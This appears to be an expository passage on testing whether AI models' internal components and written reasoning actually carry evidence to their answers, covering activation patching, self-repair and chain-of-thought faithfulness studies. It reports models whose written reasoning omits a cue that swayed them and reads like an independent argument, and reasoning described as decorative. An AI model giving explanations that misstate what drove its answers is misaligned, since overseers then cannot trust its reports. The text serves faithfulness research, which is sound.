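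A model may not use a step that seems necessary to a human. For example, locating both objects seems a natural step in judging whether a cup is left of a plate. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual tokens covering one of the two objects with an uninformative average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for locating that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy in judging how the objects were arranged fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. So the model didn't need an accurate bounding box to judge the arrangement, though the tokens around the replaced ones may still have indicated roughly where the object was. The comparison is uninformative for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was at chance on the four-option questions even before the replacement.

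### Le Catt's intervention, carried out

Activation patching with a second real image closely matches the test for stepwise dependence that Le Catt imagined for the Censor, although none of these interpretability papers makes this comparison. The patch leaves the film with fluid in the prompt and replaces one layer's state with the state that a clear film would have produced.

Le Catt's test works only if the backup has already received its signal when the intermediate stage changes. In a neural network, the backup can be a later component that reads the state the tester has overwritten. The patch then triggers the backup, so the answer stays the same and the component that produced the original answer appears to have had no effect.

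### Self-repair

Later layers of a language model can compensate when an earlier layer is disrupted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named player was known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before, which partly made up for the loss.

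Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads in several families of models. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, from which the final step calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect, in this setting, is what its own output adds to the right token's score. Replacing the output with an unrelated one removes that contribution. If no later component reacts, the score falls by the same amount, and any difference is self-repair:

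$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A tester who measured only the drop in the score would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

Some of this compensation comes from plain arithmetic. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by a number $S$ that reflects its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which scales up everything that remains:

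$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the original score is 10 and the ratio is 1.02, removing the same head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. Le Catt allowed that a mechanism could act as a censor by accident, which describes the rescaling well. But the rescaling isn't a separate censor, because it is part of how the model computes every answer.

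Self-repair is usually partial and varies widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so removing the head raises the right answer's score. A tester therefore can't correct for self-repair with a fixed percentage.

As with the two bridge documents, the remedy is to hold the backup fixed, here by freezing later components at their values from the original run. The table shows each test's result for a model that answered "Yes" to a film with fluid, assuming any backup compensates fully.

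| How the model produced "Yes" | Swap in a clear film | Patch the component | Patch it and freeze the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the component, with a backup that reads the film | Yes | No | No |
| From the component, with a backup that reads the component | Yes | Yes | No |
| From the prior, with the component idle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last test distinguishes the second model from the third. But if the component normally affects the answer through later ones, freezing all of them also blocks that route, so the component still looks idle. It's better to freeze only the suspected backup, if the tester knows which one it is.

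Patching components in groups can also reveal overlap. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added noise to the visual tokens of five models and restored the original activations, first in single components and then in whole groups. On average, the effect of restoring a group was only 0.32 times the sum of the separate effects' sizes, ignoring their signs. This ratio reflects both overlap and cancellation. Two components that each restore the whole answer would give a ratio of 0.5 because their effects overlap. Many components also pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the rest of their group, which lowers the ratio even without overlap. For example, two fully independent components with effects of +2 and −1 would give 1/3.

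### When the patch itself misleads

A copied activation may not fit the run that receives it. Many heads in the object-localization study had negative mediation fractions, especially in InternVL, meaning that copying their activations from the photograph with the object made the right answer less probable. In the example above, a patch that raised perplexity from 5 to 6 would score −1/3. The researchers suggest that the copied activations conflict with the rest of the erased photograph. A negative score doesn't show that the head makes the right answer less probable in ordinary use, where its activations and the rest of the network's come from the same image. This mismatch is like the problem with unnatural inputs, but inside the model, and using closely matched images should reduce it.

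Some patches copy only part of a component's activation, such as one weighted combination of its numbers. This can produce an effect that neither original run contained. In an invented example, a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for a film with fluid and −1 for a clear film, but no later component uses it. Raising the second would push the answer towards "Yes", but it is 0 for both films, so the component has no influence on the answer.

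Now a tester copies only the sum of the two numbers from the fluid film to the clear one and leaves their difference alone. The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so the patch adds 1 to each number:

$$(-1,\ 0) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\ 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the answer moves towards "Yes", but this doesn't prove that the model uses this combination. Copying the whole component would have given (1, 0) and no effect. If a partial patch changes the answer and the full patch doesn't, the tester should suspect an artefact of this kind, although the rest of the component could also be cancelling a real effect.

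The result depends on the measure as well. When Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B noise and copied in the question tokens' states, it identified where a drawn shape was with 100% accuracy, but its restoration score was only 0.08. They calculated accuracy by comparing only the four permitted words, and the right one always ranked first. The restoration score used the probabilities of all words, and the model gave most of the probability to words outside those four, such as "center". When the prompt listed the four options, the restoration score rose to 0.80.

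Scores based on probability also hide changes in confident answers. Suppose the margin between two answers is 6 in one run and −6 in the other, and a patch lowers it from 6 to 3. The patch has closed a quarter of the gap in margin, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, about 5% of the gap in probability. The object-recognition test could have missed a small contribution from the question's tokens in the same way, so the margin is worth reporting too.

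All these methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies behind most commercial models don't give to outsiders. A hospital that uses a closed model can still swap the films, but it would need the developer to run the patches. These studies used open vision-language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the results don't always hold from one model to another. In Osaka and colleagues' tests, blocking the image while the model processed the question made Qwen2.5-VL-32B more sensitive to later cuts throughout its answer, but InternVL3-14B became more sensitive only at the start.

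## Testing whether the written reasoning carries the evidence to the answer

Many models also produce intermediate output that anyone can read without access to the weights. A reasoning model writes a line of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Some vision-language models also crop and enlarge parts of the image, and the software adds each crop to the text so far. If a model writes "the lower left lung field is white, which suggests fluid" and then answers "Yes", a doctor will naturally assume that the X-ray led to the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

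Either of these links can be missing. A tester checks the link from film to reasoning by swapping the film and comparing the reasoning before and after. The tester checks the link from reasoning to answer by editing the reasoning, keeping the film the same, and having the model answer again. The table shows four invented models, with swaps and edits that should change a "Yes" to a "No".

| How the model works | Film swapped: reasoning changes | Film swapped: answer changes | Reasoning edited: answer changes |
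|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the film and answers from the description | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes the film but answers from the film directly | yes | yes | no |
| Describes the film but answers from the question's wording | yes | no | no |
| Makes up a description from the wording and answers from it | no | no | yes |

Only the first model's reasoning carries the evidence to its answer. The second model's answers also depend on the film, but if a doctor corrected a mistake in the model's description of it, the answer would not change.

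Even when the reasoning depends on the film and the answer depends on the reasoning, the two links may involve different sentences. The text might change with the film only where it mentions a chest drain, while the answer depends on a sentence about fluid that the model writes every time. A stricter test is to copy the model's whole reasoning for a clear film into the run on the film with fluid. This is the textual counterpart of activation patching. If the answer changes to "No", the reasoning text was enough to change it. If it stays "Yes", the model may be using the film directly, since it is still in the prompt.

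### Two experiments from 2023

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, trace current tests back to two experiments. In one, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning, reworded it, or cut it short, and had the model answer from the result. If the model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut off after the first sentence as after the tenth, it didn't need the nine later sentences to reach that answer. It may have relied on the first sentence, or it may have settled on the answer before writing anything.

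In the other experiment, Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the input that pointed towards a particular answer. The cue swayed the models, but their written reasoning left it out and read like a plausible independent argument.

The answer may still have depended on the written reasoning, since the cue could have led the model to write a biased argument that then led to the answer. A tester could check by copying the argument into a prompt without the cue. If the model still gives the cued answer, the argument was enough to produce it.

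### Wrong words and wrong crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) edited both the written reasoning and the image crops of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in on an image. The models were answering questions about small details in high-resolution images.

They had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the text by replacing the correct detail, such as an object's color, with a wrong option from the question everywhere the detail appeared. They altered the visual step by moving and resizing the crop at random so that it barely overlapped the original. They changed one part at a time and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows a model they trained themselves.

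| Benchmark and change | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Liu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, mistake in text | −13.09 | −8.20 | −17.80 |
| V* Bench, wrong crop | −1.05 | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| HR-Bench 4K, mistake in text | −13.25 | −4.51 | −17.80 |
| HR-Bench 4K, wrong crop | −0.75 | −0.14 | −0.63 |
| HR-Bench 8K, mistake in text | −9.00 | −3.16 | −16.88 |
| HR-Bench 8K, wrong crop | +0.12 | −0.55 | −1.66 |

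None of the crop effects for DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning.

That conclusion is too strong, because the full image was still available and a model that received a useless crop could have gone back to it. The two edits also weren't equivalent, since the altered text named a specific wrong answer, while a misplaced crop usually just fails to show the object. A fairer comparison would use a crop that shows the object in the same wrong color that the altered text named. The results do show that a bad crop rarely did much harm when the full image was available.

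Liu and colleagues blame these models' training, which rewarded zooming in whether or not the crop was useful. Their own reward adds a bonus if a larger model can answer the question from the crop alone, and the bonus is bigger for smaller crops. When the bonus didn't depend on crop size, their model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice.

The new reward produced better crops. On V* Bench, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 75.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for crops from Pixel-Reasoner and 59.4% for crops from DeepEyes. But this measures whether a crop supports the right answer, not whether the model used it.

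The evidence for greater dependence on the crops is weaker. The loss of 3.66 points on V* Bench is seven questions out of 191. The model answered six fewer questions correctly when the crop was replaced with noise and five fewer when the relevant part was masked, and neither loss was significant. The new model's answers also depended more on its text. On V* Bench, the effect of a wrong crop was about a fifth of the effect of a textual mistake, as it was for Pixel-Reasoner.

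### When the intermediate result fixes the answer

It is often unclear what answer an edit to free text should produce. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which an intermediate result determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking the statements on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In one case, the model marked seven of eight statements true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the true marks to false and asked for the grade again, with the student's answer unchanged, the model correctly gave 6.

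Agreement between the checklist and the grade before the edit is weak evidence, because the model could have worked out both separately from the student's answer. The researchers' measure of strong faithfulness therefore requires agreement before and after the edit. Let $m_i$ be the intermediate result in case $i$, $C(m_i)$ the answer it implies, and $y_i$ the model's answer. With asterisks for the values after the edit,

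$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ C(m_i^*) = y_i^*\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the 12 open models tested.

| Task | Intermediate result | Agreement before edit | Agreement after edit | Both (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
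| Checking claims | answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | values of variables at each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Part of the gap between the first and last percentages may come from the model making mistakes rather than ignoring its checklist. Suppose a model always uses its checklist but miscounts one time in five. If its mistakes are independent, it agrees with the checklist 80% of the time before the edit but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time both before and after, a gap of 16 points.

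To remove such errors, Somov and colleagues had models pass the intermediate result to a tool that calculated the answer. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 points. But the tool also prevents a model from ignoring the edit and answering from the original input, so we can't tell from the smaller gap which problem the tool solved. Recording which wrong answers the models gave would help. A model that ignores the edited checklist should repeat its original 7, while a model that miscounts should also give other grades.

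The program results suggest that larger models did not use the edited values. The smallest Qwen3 model's output matched its intermediate values 26% of the time both before and after the edit, while the largest model's match rate fell from 74% to 17%. A model that can follow the original program should be able to finish from an altered value, so the largest model probably recalculated the output from the code.

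Failing the test isn't necessarily a fault. In one example, a program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result. The researchers changed the intermediate value from 4 to 7, so the expected output became 14. A model that answers 8 fails, but it may have noticed that 7 was wrong, and the standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might have changed the values.

Telling the models to trust the intermediate result had mixed effects. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3-8B's strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training it to prefer answers that followed the edits raised strong faithfulness on grading to 73%. On claims, the training raised agreement between its reasoning and answers before the edit from 72% to 93%, but strong faithfulness fell slightly to 29%. A model's reasoning and answers can therefore become more consistent without the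 answers depending more on the reasoning.

Strong faithfulness also covers only the link from the reasoning to the answer. To find out whether the checklist came from the student's work, a tester would have to change the student's answer and see whether the right marks changed.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". When models judged whether reviews were positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% for o4-mini.

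Written reasoning has low necessity if deleting a single sentence rarely changes the answer. Such reasoning is called "decorative" if it also does little for accuracy, and "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy. For example, written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics problems by 94 points, but deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers.

The obvious objection is redundancy, or overdetermination among sentences: if two of them carry the same information, deleting either one changes nothing.

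Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, each sufficient, deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity $N$ is at most $1/k$. For GPT-5.4, $N = 0.001$ and $1/N = 1{,}000$. They conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 separate routes to a positive-or-negative judgement, which is absurd.

The calculation runs the wrong way:

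$$N \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{N}$$

It shows that there are at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. The objection therefore stands, and a necessity of 0.1% doesn't show that the reasoning was decorative.

The model could also have used the review itself, which stayed in the prompt. A model can tell that "very, very slow" is negative without any reasoning. A better test would alter every sentence that makes a given point, as Liu and colleagues did with their textual mistakes, and would be run again with the review hidden.

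One of the study's experiments fits the redundancy explanation. Claude Opus's necessity was 3% on invented reviews with a single clue, but 35% on reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The sentences of the reasoning are likely to repeat the same point when there is only one clue, while each may add something different when the clues conflict.

The high scores need checking too. When o4-mini received the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Many of these runs may have produced no readable answer, and if the deletion runs had the same problem, the scoring could have counted missing answers as changed ones. Elsewhere in the study, Claude Opus's necessity on the news-topic task fell from 73% to 3.5% after the researchers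 fixed the software that extracted answers.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high necessity scores of models such as o4-mini to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. o4-mini's scores are weak support for that claim until someone checks the unreadable answers.

### Why scoring only right answers can mislead

Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. This can change the result even if every measurement is accurate.

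In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones. When a tester edits its reasoning, its answer changes to match the edit on 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. Within each group, this rate is the same whether the original answer was right or wrong.

| | Easy | Hard | Total | Share that follow the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 60% |
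| Correctly answered questions | 72 of 90 | 12 of 30 | 84 of 120 | 70% |

The second figure is higher only because most of the correctly answered questions are easy. Pan and Pan give a general formula. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer follows the edit and $C$ be 1 if the original answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.06, and 0.06/0.60 gives the difference of 10 points.

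Pan and Pan measured such a difference with GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The model followed the edit on 507 of all the problems (50.7%) and on 299 of the 515 it had originally answered correctly (58.1%). The second rate was higher for all four models that made mistakes on the original problems, by 1.6 to 7.4 points, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance.

These edits changed a value in the problem rather than in the model's reasoning, so the model had to solve the revised problem to follow an edit. A model that solves one version will often solve the other. The difference could be larger or smaller for edits to reasoning, but the formula still holds.

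Selection can also lower the estimate, because a model that gets many answers right from memory will have more correct answers that didn't need the reasoning. In a theoretical example from Pan and Pan, one model follows edits on 45.0% of all questions and another on 70.0%, but the ranking reverses on correctly answered questions, to 50.4% and 30.8%. The example assumes that reasoning without a shortcut almost never succeeds, and the main experiments detected no shortcuts.

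In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, and they conclude that models are easier to disrupt than to correct. This comparison has a related problem, because they could test corrections only on cases where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder. Testers should score every case for which they know the expected answer, and report the cases the model answered correctly separately.

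### Judging whether the reasoning fits the image

Some researchers also use "faithfulness" for a different property, whether what the reasoning says about the image is true. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, use a second vision-language model as a judge:

1. The judge writes a detailed description of the image.
2. It divides the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception ("the car is red") or reasoning ("so it isn't the taxi").
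3. It marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

They compared several judges with two human annotators on 300 examples. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with the humans on which steps were perception, but only 0.69 on which were faithful. Asking it to explain its verdicts lowered the correlation on faithfulness to 0.65.

This method can reveal false statements in the reasoning even when the answer is correct. But it measures only whether the input supports each statement, which doesn't establish dependence. A model that writes "the heart is a normal size" about every X-ray will usually be right about healthy patients without using the image. Even a true statement that came from the image may have no effect on the answer.

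Uppaal and colleagues also have the model rewrite unfaithful steps and continue from the new version. This can make the explanation more accurate, but a tester would still have to edit the rewritten step to find out whether the answer depends on it.

Contradictions are easier to detect because they don't require a judge. For *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) made pairs of photographs that differ in known ways, then asked models whether the two were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Several open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate fell from 19.0% to 11.4%.

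If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model that always reports a difference never contradicts itself and is right about every pair that has one. Adding pairs of identical photographs would catch this, because the model would report differences in those too. To test the reasoning as well, a tester could undo a known difference, for example by restoring a car's original color, and check whether the model stops mentioning it.
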